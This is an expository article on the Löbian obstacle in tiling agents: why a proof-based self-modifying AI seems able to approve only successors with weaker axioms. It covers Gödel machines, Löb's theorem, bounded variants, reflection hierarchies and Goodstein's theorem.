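# Loss of proof strength in chains of self-modifying agents, and whether probabilistic self-trust prevents it

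## What it means for an agent to trust a successor by proof

In the theory of self-improving artificial intelligence, a tiling agent is one that approves successors that reason and choose as it does, so the same design can repeat across generations like tiles across a floor. The successor may be a separate agent that the first one builds, or the first agent itself after it rewrites its own code. Much of the theory concerns agents that accept a successor only on mathematical proof that it is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, seems to prevent such an agent from approving a successor with the same axioms as its own. The agent can still approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor faces the same restriction, so the axioms get weaker with each generation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who raised the problem, compared the logical strength of such a chain to a telomere,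 the cap on the end of a chromosome that gets shorter as cells divide.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post that announced the main paper on the subject, gives a more modest reason than perfectionism for demanding proof. An agent that rewrites itself many times should not run an independent risk of catastrophe at each rewrite, because those risks accumulate. Something like proof might keep them from accumulating.

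### Two registers

In a small example, a machine has two registers, memory cells that each hold a whole number, and the goal is to fill them with numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. Writing a wrong pair would do harm, so agent A writes a pair (a, b) only after finding a proof that a + b = 8 and a × b = 12, a condition abbreviated as Good(a, b). A's search eventually reaches 2 and 6, and A proves Good(2, 6) with one addition and one multiplication, then writes the numbers. If the search fails, A leaves the registers alone, which is harmless. The *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a less technical guide to the 2013 paper, describes the same standard of safety, under which an action is acceptable if it leads either to the goal or to nothing of importance. Such an agent is a satisficer, meaning that it accepts any action that meets a fixed threshold and does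 not look for the best one.

Suppose A can also build agent B, which searches faster than A and follows the same rule. Since building B is an action like any other, A needs a proof that it leads either to nothing or to a good pair in the registers. From B's code, A can prove that B writes a pair only when B has proved that pair good. But A needs to prove that B writes a pair only when the pair *is* good. The difficulty lies in the easily missed step from the first statement to the second, which requires that any pair B proves good is in fact good.

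With numbers this small, A could require B to multiply them before writing, or A could do the job itself. But the registers stand in for goals that no short calculation can check when the agent acts, so the agent has only a proof to rely on.

### Theories, proofs and soundness

A theory, or formal system, is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication, and induction. By induction, if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every natural number. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules. A program can check a proof line by line without understanding what the formulas mean. From here on, A and B both use PA.

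Because a proof is a finite string of symbols, a single number can encode it. "n encodes a proof of φ" is then a statement of arithmetic, and a computer can check it for any particular n. Logicians write □φ for "some number encodes a proof of φ", and they add a subscript to the box when it matters which theory they mean. This notation lets a theory prove statements about provability, including its own. □φ is a different claim from φ. For example, □Good(2, 6) means that a proof of Good(2, 6) exists, which is a claim about strings of symbols rather than about the numbers 2 and 6.

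A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, written ¬□(0 = 1). It is sound if all its theorems are true of the standard natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Soundness is the stronger property, since a consistent theory can still have a false axiom. It also matters more for an agent that acts on its theorems, because a false theorem can lead to a harmful action even if the theory is consistent.

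Arithmetic has no formula that means "true" for all its own sentences, so PA cannot express its soundness in one sentence. It can express it piecemeal. The soundness schema for a theory T is the collection of statements "if T proves φ, then φ", or □φ → φ, one for each formula φ. A's missing step is a handful of cases from this collection. A can prove

- for all a and b, if B writes (a, b), then □Good(a, b),

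and it needs

- for all a and b, if B writes (a, b), then Good(a, b).

To get from the first line to the second, A needs □Good(a, b) → Good(a, b) for whatever pair B might write.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents A from ruling out even a crude blunder by B. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a textbook, states that no consistent theory can prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can list its axioms. Take the pair (3, 5), with product 15. PA easily refutes Good(3, 5). But if A knows only the rule B follows, it must prove that PA contains no proof of Good(3, 5) to be sure that B will not write 3 and 5. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a theory that fails to prove even one is consistent. A would therefore have proved PA consistent from within PA, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem unless PA is inconsistent.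 Löb's theorem extends the point to the rest of the schema: PA proves □φ → φ only for those φ that it already proves.

The same theorem supplies an example of a theory that is consistent but not sound, which is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, the new axiom is false, but adding it produces no contradiction, because a contradiction would amount to a proof in PA of PA's own consistency, which the theorem rules out.

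It also gives a way to rank theories by logical strength, which is how much they can prove. Logicians usually compare theories by which other theories they can prove consistent or sound. PA together with the axiom "PA is consistent" proves something that PA cannot. The set theory ZFC, in which mathematicians can formalise nearly all of their work, goes much further and proves that every theorem of PA is true. Another measure of strength uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. A theory's proof-theoretic ordinal marks how far it can carry arguments by induction.

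### Judging a successor without predicting it

A could avoid the schema by working out in advance what B will write. If A can show that B will write 2 and 6, then it only has to prove Good(2, 6), and B's reliability doesn't matter. But then A has already solved the problem itself and doesn't need B.

The Vingean principle turns this observation into a requirement that an agent judge a successor by its general properties, without predicting its particular actions. It is named after Vernor Vinge, the novelist who wrote of a point in history past which extrapolation breaks down. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment extensively, points out that anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making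 those moves. Its programmers gave up the ability to predict its moves in order to build a machine that played better than they did, but they still had good grounds to expect it to win. According to the Arbital entry *Vingean reflection*, they reasoned about how the program searched the tree of moves and replies, and came to a justified but abstract belief that it was trying to win and was doing so effectively.

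A person could predict Deep Blue's moves by carrying out all its computations by hand, as a reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* suggests, but that would amount to running Deep Blue very slowly. So a parent that has to run its successor in full before approving it gains nothing by building it.

In the logical setting, the principle requires that what the successor senses, computes and does appear only inside quantifiers ("for all" and "there is"). A may therefore rely on "for all a and b, if B writes (a, b), then Good(a, b)", but not on "B writes (2, 6)". Ordinary decision theory cannot draw this distinction. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, classical Bayesian theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent can know that its future self will act rationally only by knowing which policy that self will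 follow.

### One proof at a time, or all of them at once

No individual proof creates the obstacle, because A could accept any proof it was able to check. Suppose B had to send each proof to A before touching the registers, and it submitted a proof of Good(2, 6). A uses the same theory, so once it had followed the proof to the last line, it would have proved Good(2, 6) itself, without assuming that PA is sound. The *Walkthrough* states the general fact when it glosses Löb's theorem as saying that no system can trust its own proofs "until it witnesses them".

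A must decide whether to build a more capable successor, B, before B has proved anything. B's later proofs will depend on observations and searches that A has not made, and if A could list all those proofs beforehand, it would be predicting B again. A also cannot always check B's proofs as they are produced. If B is A's own rewritten code, A no longer exists to check them, and if B is a separate machine, it can go no faster than A can read.

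So A needs a guarantee that covers every proof B might ever find. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, attributes the extra difficulty of delegation to this requirement. An agent need only endorse one judgement to license a single action, but to hand over to a second agent it must affirm in advance that any such judgement the second agent might make is correct. Relaxing the standard carelessly is also dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, warn that too powerful a mechanism for reasoning about successors leads to inconsistency, and so perhaps to obviously bad rewrites, while too weak a mechanism prevents the agent from making obviously good ones.

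### From the Gödel machine to the tiling paper

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the first detailed design for an agent of this kind, called the Gödel machine. Its initial software consists of an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program itself, what the designer knows of the environment, and a utility function that penalizes computing time. It generates candidate programs, each paired with a proof, until one of the proofs shows that running its candidate now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is (the "target theorem"). The machine then runs that candidate, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

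If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching and can still make any better rewrite it finds later. A rewrite that passes the test is therefore also better than waiting for a later one, so Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal, relative to the machine's resources and its initial search strategy. He concedes that the machine must pass over any improvement whose value it cannot prove, for instance because its axioms are too weak. This does not trouble him much, because he argues that humans cannot do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists.

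Yudkowsky thought the concession hid a serious problem. On the SL4 mailing list in October 2004, he argued that before switching to a new proof verifier, a Gödel machine would have to prove the soundness schema for it, which says that if the verifier accepts P, then P. Wei Dai replied that the machine need only prove that the new verifier accepts the same theorems as the old one, and accepts them faster. Yudkowsky (2004), in the email *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, answered that faster is not necessarily better. If a machine's program makes it keep pressing a button that gives it the equivalent of an electric shock, doubling the program's speed doubles the shocks. An equivalent but faster verifier is an improvement only if the old one works, which the machine cannot prove. He suggested using a separate, hardcoded test to govern changes to the verifier, but remarked that this would weaken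 the claim that the machine can rewrite every part of itself. Ames (2004), in the same thread, suggested that people escape the problem because they accept a reasonable level of doubt, an early hint of later attempts to replace proof with probability.

Yudkowsky brought the problem to a wider audience at the 2011 Singularity Summit. His talk was largely about it, according to *AI reflection problem*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared. One commenter on the post doubts that Löb's theorem is the Gödel machine's main weakness. The commenter argues that the first rewrite has to be so good that the machine may search forever without finding a proof for it, for reasons unrelated to trust in a successor.

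Another early LessWrong post, *Clarification of AI reflection problem*, considers a Gödel machine whose candidate replacement differs only in having a faster proof checker. The obvious reason to switch is that the new machine will examine more proofs and act on the good ones, but this assumes that the shared axioms are consistent, which the old machine cannot prove. The machine would therefore need a different justification for rewriting itself, and the argument does not rule one out. It could still create an agent with a more restricted set of axioms that it can prove consistent, and that agent could create another with fewer axioms still. The agent's proof-theoretic strength would drop with every self-modification, a decline that the post describes using Yudkowsky's comparison to a telomere, and could not rise again without giving up provable correctness.

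Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized the problem in their 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent that acts on proofs cannot justify a successor that uses the same theory, because it cannot prove that theory sound. They call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) still lists the Löbian obstacle, tiling agents and Vingean reflection as related work. The draft uses first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there is", because it has good tools for reasoning about proofs, though according to the post that announced the draft, this logic fits most real environments poorly.

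Löb's theorem limits what an agent can justify to itself by proof. It does not stop an engineer from letting a program rewrite itself whenever the new version does better on a set of tests, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not claim that the difficulty will block AI. Yudkowsky took much the same position in 2004, when he told the mailing list that he had brought up the Gödel machine to make the nature of the challenge clear and was not asking anyone to patch it.

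## Why a successor must use a weaker theory

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's derivation, a parent A reasons in a theory T, its successor B reasons in a theory T′, and both share a goal G. As with the registers, G counts as met if nothing important happens, so a successor that does nothing causes no trouble. B takes an action b only after finding a proof in T′ of "if B does b, then G". A follows the same kind of rule with T, so before building B it needs a proof in T of "if A builds B, then G".

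Write D(b) for "B does b" and □′ for provability in T′. A's argument, for every action b, runs as follows:

1. D(b) → □′(D(b) → G), from reading B's code.
2. □′(D(b) → G) → (D(b) → G), from the soundness schema for T′.
3. D(b) → (D(b) → G), from lines 1 and 2.
4. D(b) → G, because line 3 only repeats its condition.

B will do either something or nothing, and G holds in both cases, so A has its proof. T can prove line 1 without knowing which action B will choose, and lines 3 and 4 follow by ordinary logic. The argument therefore depends on whether T can prove line 2.

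### The same gap in an agent with a fallback

Fallenstein and Soares find the same difficulty in an agent that compares expected utilities, not only in agents whose goal is either met or missed. Their agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for every observation and can be as cautious as "do nothing". It also has a suggester, a capable program that nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least that of the default. The agent takes the suggested action if a verifier finds the proof valid, and otherwise takes the default. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can conclude that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however unreliable the suggester is.

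Now let the suggested action be a rewrite that leaves the agent with a new suggester, a new fallback and a theory T′. Fallenstein and Soares derive the proof that the verifier demands from three claims:

- The expected utility of the rewrite is the average value of the new agent's responses to whatever it may observe next. A separate term covers the chance that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down.
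- If the new agent always used its new fallback, the result would be at least as good as the old fallback.
- Whatever it observes, the new agent does at least as well as its new fallback.

The first two are assumptions about the environment. The last is the designers' own argument for choosing this architecture, and Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to justify its successor by the same argument. T can prove from the code that the new agent either uses its fallback or acts on a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good. But the designers also relied on their belief that provable comparisons are true, and the agent needs that step too. This is the same step as line 2, in an agent that uses probabilities to handle uncertainty about the world.

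### The proof of Löb's theorem

Suppose B uses A's theory, so that T′ = T, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for PA and for stronger theories whose axioms a machine can list:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because a proof is a finite object that T can check.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ yields a proof of ψ.
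- T proves □φ → □□φ, which is the checking of proofs carried out inside T.

It also needs a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if L is provable, then φ". L cannot contain a complete copy of itself, so it describes itself by number. A simple program e can read the number of any formula with a gap for one number and return the number of the sentence made by putting the formula's own number into its gap. Let β(x) be the formula "if the sentence with number e(x) is provable, then φ", and let L be the sentence made by putting β's own number into β. Given β's number, e returns the number of L, so T proves L ↔ (□L → φ).

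Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), because T can check its proof of line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by distributing the box over the arrow.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by distributing it once more.
5. □L → □□L, the third fact about provability.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. **□L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ.**
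8. L, because line 7 is the other side of the equivalence.
9. □L, because T can check its proof of line 8.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

If A and its successor B both use the theory T, A's reasoning fails at line 7. Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ, true or false. Line 7 infers φ from "φ is provable", which is the step A needs to rely on B's proofs, and by line 10 T has proved φ. So T can take that step only for statements it proves anyway.

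In A's argument, φ is "if B does b, then G". If T proved the soundness step for that statement, then by Löb's theorem T would prove the statement itself, without the line that A derived from B's code. The same would be true of any other program for which T proved the step, including one that checks nothing before it acts, so an agent that trusted its own theory in this way would have no reason to look at its successor's code.

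A parent whose theory is stronger than its successor's avoids this result, because the numbered proof fails at line 9. Let □ now stand for provability in B's theory T′, and suppose that A's theory T proves □φ → φ. Lines 1 to 8 still hold in T, but line 9 now requires a proof of L in T′. A's proof of L used □φ → φ, which T′ does not prove. A can therefore trust B about φ without having proved φ.

Suppose T proves the whole soundness schema for T′. Whenever T′ proves a statement, T proves that such a proof exists and therefore, by soundness, proves the statement itself. So T proves everything that T′ proves. When φ is 0 = 1, the schema implies that T′ is consistent, so T also proves the consistency of T′, which T′ cannot prove unless T′ is inconsistent. B's theory is therefore strictly weaker than A's, and how many generations pass before the strength runs out depends on how strong the chain's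 first theory was.

### Adding trust as an axiom

Since T cannot prove its own soundness, one might add the soundness schema to it as a set of axioms. If these axioms describe the original theory, the addition is harmless. For example, PA together with the soundness schema for PA proves only truths, provided that PA does. But an agent using this enlarged theory can vouch only for successors that use plain PA. The addition therefore provides enough strength for one more generation but does not solve the original problem.

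For the design to repeat, the new axioms must describe the enlarged theory, including the axioms themselves. Such a theory can be written using the device that produced L, as Fallenstein and Soares do for an extension of ZFC. The axiom for 0 = 1 then amounts to the claim that the theory is consistent. The theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. Löb's theorem gives the same result, because every φ now satisfies the theorem's assumption and the theory therefore proves every φ.

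An agent that uses this theory can prove that 3 and 5 are a good pair, and it can prove any successor safe, so requiring a proof no longer makes it cautious. The ten lines above show how to construct these proofs, so the agent doesn't have to find a contradiction by chance. Fallenstein and Soares also describe an informal version of this failure, in which an agent can put off its task forever because it trusts its later selves too much.

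An agent cannot avoid the problem by leaving out statements like 0 = 1 and adding trust axioms only for practical ones, such as whether a given action reaches the goal. This restriction might work if Gödel's theorem were the only limit, because that theorem concerns only consistency. But the proof of Löb's theorem works for any statement φ, whatever it is about. If the agent trusts its own theory about φ, the ten-line argument gives a proof of φ. The agent would therefore come to believe every statement it chose to trust its theory about, with no further evidence.

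For the suggester-verifier agent, the selected statement compares an action with the new fallback. Fallenstein and Soares work out that an agent using the same theory as its successor would have to prove that every action, after every observation, is at least as good as what the new fallback would do. The new fallback would therefore have to be the worst possible policy. If the fallback is "do nothing", the agent would have to believe that no action is worse than doing nothing. When parent and successor share a theory, the only statements that can be selected without harm are those the theory already proves, and the agent needs no trust for those. When their theories differ, restricting the kind of statement can help.

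### Three principles that conflict

Löb's theorem alone doesn't stop anyone from building a machine. It becomes an obstacle for an agent that satisfies three principles together.

The Vingean principle requires A to reason about every action b that B might take, rather than about one specific action. Without the principle, A would not need the soundness schema, but it could never build a successor whose conclusions it could not have reached itself.

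The tiling principle sets T′ equal to T. An agent that drops the principle can approve a successor with a weaker theory, or a fixed program that builds no successors. That may be acceptable for an agent that expects to rewrite itself once or twice, but not for one that plans a long series of improvements.

The third is the naturalistic principle, under which an agent treats its successor as part of the world and judges building one by the same standard as any other action. Fallenstein and Soares build this into their formalism by defining an action to include both external activity, such as a command to a robot's arm, and the internal state in which the agent leaves itself, so even keeping the old code is a choice with consequences. They take the idea from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who proposed modeling an agent as part of its environment. By contrast, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical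 model of an ideal agent, assumes that its future versions will choose the actions with the highest expected utility, so it doesn't need to prove anything about them and doesn't face the Löbian obstacle.

An agent could copy this feature of AIXI by adopting a separate rule for self-modification, such as "approve any successor that uses theory T and follows this same rule". B would satisfy the rule, so A could approve it without a soundness schema, and the design could repeat indefinitely. This is the most tempting of the three concessions, and Yudkowsky suggested a version of it in 2004, a hardcoded test for new verifiers.

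But the rule has no connection to the goal. Suppose A writes its pair one register at a time and builds a copy that works on the same two registers. A has proved that 2 and 6 are a good pair, the copy has proved the same of 6 and 2, and both are right. If A fills the first register and the copy fills the second, the registers hold 2 and 2, which neither proof covers. An agent that judged the copy by its consequences would have to rule this out before building it, but an agent with a separate rule approves the copy because it has the right theory and code.

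The rule also has to separate self-modification from an agent's other actions, but there is no physical boundary between them. A might order parts from a factory that assembles B, or leave notes from which an engineer writes B's code. Fallenstein and Soares add that a self-improving system may have reason to become something very different from its first version, such as a program spread over many computers in which no single part plays the role of the agent. A rule that approves only exact copies would forbid this, along with most improvements. A looser rule needs a way to tell which differences are harmless, and if the agent has to prove that they are, it faces the original problem again.

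### Whether a Gödel machine escapes

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine seems to avoid the need for a weaker theory, because its target theorem only compares rewriting itself with continuing unchanged. If the old and new versions rely on the same unproved assumption, that assumption might cancel out of the comparison.

Fallenstein and Soares model a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent to see whether the obstacle applies to it. The agent's fallback is to remain a suggester-verifier agent with the same fallback, and so on. Doing nothing is then the special case in which the agent rewrites itself into an identical copy. If the agent considers a new version that verifies proofs in the same theory, the obstacle arises in its usual form.

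The machine must also prove that the rewrite is strictly better than keeping its present code, so it needs an upper limit on how well that code will do. But it can't prove that its present theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the verifier might accept a proof of anything. The suggester might then happen to offer the best possible policy, with a proof that exploits the contradiction, and the verifier would accept it. This is very unlikely, but the machine can't rule it out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than keeping its present code.

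So the assumption does not cancel in the way the objection needs. If the machine required only that a rewrite be no worse, it could approve an exact copy of itself, because both sides of the comparison would be the same quantity, but it would gain nothing. Fallenstein and Soares show that their own method of justifying a rewrite fails for Gödel machines, but they leave open whether such a machine could find a proof for a particular rewrite in another way.

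### Limits on the length of proofs

Another objection is that every real machine stops searching at some point. If B considers only proofs of up to k characters, A needs to trust only what T can prove with proofs that short. Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, so it no longer seems to apply.

For a single fixed limit k, T can in principle confirm that no string of k characters or fewer proves a contradiction, because there are only finitely many such strings and T can check them one by one. But the number of strings grows exponentially with k, and a parent that checks them all has carried out B's entire search before building B. A would like one general argument that covers B whatever its limit.

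Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a bounded form of Löb's theorem that obstructs such an argument. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that rises with k. Suppose T proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. In an efficient proof system, f(k) only has to outgrow every fixed multiple of the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of digits in k.

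The proof follows the ten lines above but also counts the characters used at each step. A statement ψ(k) replaces L and is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof within g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g is a smaller limit than f. Joining two proofs adds some characters, and so does proving that a proof exists. Critch chooses g so that the total stays below f(k) once k is large, so the trust assumption still applies at the critical step. T then has a proof of fixed length that ψ(k) holds for every k beyond a certain point. Applying this proof to a particular k adds only a line or two containing the digits of k, so for large k the result fits within g(k). This is the bounded counterpart of line 9, and p(k) follows.

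Critch applied the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. He considers a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. The programs cooperate when k is large. Finding a proof of cooperation makes FairBot cooperate, so "if this is provable within k characters, then it is true" holds by the design of the program, and the bounded theorem then implies that both cooperate. A proof that B's action is good does not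 make the action good, so in that case the same premise has to come from trust in the theory, and the theorem turns that trust into an unsupported belief.

The bounded theorem holds for an ordinary system of arithmetic, without special assumptions about its efficiency. Critch assumes that the proof system can represent computable functions, that it writes numbers compactly, and that proofs may introduce abbreviations. He leaves open how many characters the system needs to prove that a proof of a given length exists, but estimates that for practical theorem provers this number grows in proportion to that length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) assume less in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They use PA with two extra symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", without abbreviations, and prove that this number is at most polynomial in the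 length of the original proof. A polynomial bound is enough because the proofs in question have lengths of around log k, and any fixed power of log k is smaller than k once k is large enough. They also checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs mechanically.

Both versions apply only above a threshold, which they show exists without giving its value. Below it, or for one particular limit, A might still find a proof of B's reliability much shorter than a search through every string. Duclaux and colleagues examine how short such proofs can be. In one example, a program searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it will defect. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. In a sound system the search must fail, because success would make the program do the opposite of what it had proved, so the program defects. Any proof that the search fails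 and the program therefore defects must be longer than k characters, or the search would have found it. Proving that a search fails can thus take more characters than the search allowed.

A parent that wants to rule out a blunder by B faces a similar problem, because it must show that B's search will not find a proof of a false statement. The basic case is proving that no contradiction can be derived within n characters. Such a proof needs at least n^ε characters for some fixed ε greater than zero, a bound that Duclaux and colleagues credit to Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák. Since ε may be small, a proof of about n characters might still be enough, and Duclaux and colleagues describe that question as open. If the proof does have to be longer than n, a parent can prove its successor safe in this sense only by working with a larger limit than the successor has. The chain would then keep the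 same theory, but the limit on proof length would shrink with each generation, even though B was built to search further than A.

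## How many generations the strength can last, and what is lost

The length of a chain of agents depends on how much logical strength its designers put into the first theory. They can build that strength one level at a time, starting from a theory T that they trust, such as PA. T+1 consists of T and the soundness schema for T, T+2 adds the soundness schema for T+1, and so on.

The schema has to cover formulas with a variable, because a parent reasons about every pair its successor might write. For a formula φ(n) about a number n, the schema is "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". Logicians call this uniform reflection. Local reflection, which covers only complete sentences one at a time, is much weaker.

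Fallenstein and Soares take ZFC as the bottom theory, T, and consider an agent at T+7. Its axioms include the soundness schema for T+6, so it can prove that a successor at T+6 is safe. By Gödel's theorem, it cannot do this for a successor at T+7 or higher, because those theories contain all the axioms of T+7. The successor at T+6 can approve one at T+5, and so on, until the seventh rewrite produces an agent that uses only T.

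That last agent can still fill registers based on its own proofs, but it has no schema left for approving another agent like itself. If T is PA, the chain can go a little further, because PA proves the soundness schema for any fragment of itself that restricts induction to formulas of a fixed complexity. The extra generations then require giving up axioms of PA itself.

### Levels past infinity

There is no highest finite level, but T+ω has the axioms of every finite level and is above them all. Here ω (omega) is the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals number the places in an ordered list, including places that come after infinitely many others. The ordinal ω is the first after all the counting numbers 0, 1, 2, …, and it is followed by ω+1, ω+2, …. The first ordinal after all of these is ω·2. Similarly, ω² is the first after all the multiples ω·2, ω·3, ω·4, …, and ω^ω is the first after all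 the finite powers of ω.

The theory T+(α+1) adds the soundness schema for T+α. At an ordinal with no immediate predecessor, such as ω or ω², the theory consists of the axioms of all earlier levels.

Every nonempty collection of ordinals has a smallest member. A sequence that went down forever would have no smallest member, so every descending sequence stops after finitely many steps. An agent at level α can approve only successors at levels below α, for the same reason as at T+7, so its chain of successors is finite even if α is infinite.

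An agent at T+ω has the soundness schema for each T+n separately, so it can approve a successor at T+1000 or at T+1,000,000. It cannot approve a successor that will settle on a finite level later, because that requires the general claim that T+n is sound for every n. This claim amounts to the soundness of T+ω, since a proof in T+ω is finite, uses axioms from only finitely many levels, and so is already a proof in some T+n. The agent therefore has to choose a specific n at its first rewrite. If it chooses 1000, the chain gets 1000 more rewrites, and the agent has set this limit before any of its more capable descendants exist.

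A higher starting level lets the agents put off the choice or make it several times:

| Starting level | How the chain can use it |
|---|---|
| 7 | At most seven rewrites |
| ω | The first rewrite fixes a number n, and at most n more follow |
| ω+3 | Three rewrites can pass before the one that fixes n |
| ω·2 | The first rewrite fixes how many can pass before an agent must fix a second number |
| ω² | The first rewrite fixes how many times later agents can choose a new number |

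### What a lost level costs in theorems

An agent that steps down from T+1 to T loses the proof that T is consistent, along with some theorems that do not mention proofs. The best known of these theorems is about sequences that the logician Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944.

Each step in a Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of some base, with the exponents written the same way. The step replaces the base everywhere with the next integer, then subtracts 1. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, illustrates the replacement with 34 in base 3, which is 3³ + 3·2 + 1. Changing each base 3 to a 4 gives 4⁴ + 4·2 + 1, or 265. Subtracting 1 leaves 264, and the next step changes the base from 4 to 5.

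The usual sequences begin in base 2. The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence starting from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for a very long time. It eventually reaches 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

Goodstein proved that every such sequence ends by replacing the base with ω. The sequence from 4 then becomes:

- 4 = 2² becomes ω^ω.
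- 26 = 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2.
- 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1.
- 60 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2.
- 83 becomes ω²·2 + ω + 5.

Changing the base does not change the ordinal, because ω replaces both the old base and the new one. Subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. The ordinals therefore decrease even while the numbers grow, so the sequence must end. In the last line an ω becomes a 5, much as the agent at T+ω has to replace ω with a finite number, except that here the current base determines the number.

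All these ordinals are smaller than ε0 (epsilon-zero), the first ordinal after the list ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The ordinals for any one sequence stay below some member of that list, and PA can prove that a descent from there ends. So PA proves that the sequence from 4 ends, and likewise for any other starting number. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove the single statement that all the sequences end. In a proof published the following year, Cichon traced this to the number of steps, which, as a function of the starting number, grows faster than any function that PA can prove to have a value for every input.

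PA+1 does prove the general statement. A fixed method turns any starting number m into a PA proof that the sequence from m ends, and PA can prove that the method works. PA therefore proves "for every m, PA proves that the sequence from m ends". The soundness schema lets PA+1 drop the words "PA proves" and conclude that every sequence ends.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used this example in their draft without verifying it, but the logic literature confirms it. According to Cheng's *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024), PA proves that Goodstein's statement is equivalent to the claim that whenever PA proves that a number with some checkable property exists, such a number does exist. This claim about PA's own reliability is a small part of the soundness schema for PA.

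Suppose a plan depends on a program that takes a number and follows its Goodstein sequence to the end. A parent at PA+1 can prove that the program finishes on every input. Its successor at PA can prove this for any particular number but not for all numbers at once, so it has to reject a plan that needs the program to finish on every input.

The loss to ordinary mathematics is still small. Cheng lists several other natural statements that PA cannot prove, including the Paris–Harrington principle in combinatorics, and finds them all equivalent to the same limited claim. An agent keeps them all when it steps down from PA+7 to PA+6 but loses them all when it steps down from PA+1 to PA. Cheng adds that some concrete statements do not fit this pattern and correspond instead to the reliability of theories stronger than PA.

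An agent with only local reflection, or only axioms such as "PA is consistent", would never be able to prove Goodstein's theorem. Solomon Feferman showed that adding these axioms to PA, even over infinitely many levels, yields nothing beyond what PA proves with the help of true Π1 statements. A Π1 statement has the form "for every number n, P(n)", where a computation can check each P(n).

Adding true Π1 statements to PA does not help it prove Goodstein's theorem, because they do not let PA prove that faster-growing functions have a value for every input. Suppose PA uses such a statement to prove that a certain search always succeeds. Then PA alone can prove that a modified search, which also looks for a counterexample to the statement, always stops. Since the statement is true, there is no counterexample, and the modified search finds what the original would have found.

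### Measuring strength with ordinals

PA's limit on Goodstein sequences comes from a more general limit at ε0. As Rathjen explains, Gerhard Gentzen found a way in the 1930s to assign an ordinal below ε0 to every proof in PA. He also gave a procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, repeating the procedure would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals. So a proof that no computable sequence of ordinals below ε0 descends forever would also prove that PA is consistent.

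Gödel's theorem therefore implies that PA cannot prove that all these descents end, although PA can prove that descents from any particular ordinal below ε0 end. This is why ε0 is PA's proof-theoretic ordinal.

Each level of the hierarchy has a larger proof-theoretic ordinal than the level below it. The ordinal of PA+1 is ε1, that of PA+7 is ε7, and that of PA+ω is ε_ω, where ε0 is the smallest ordinal α for which ω^α = α and ε1 is the next. These values follow from Ulf Schmerl's formula, which *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) describes as a useful tool for such calculations. A rewrite from PA+7 to PA+6 lowers the ordinal from ε7 to ε6.

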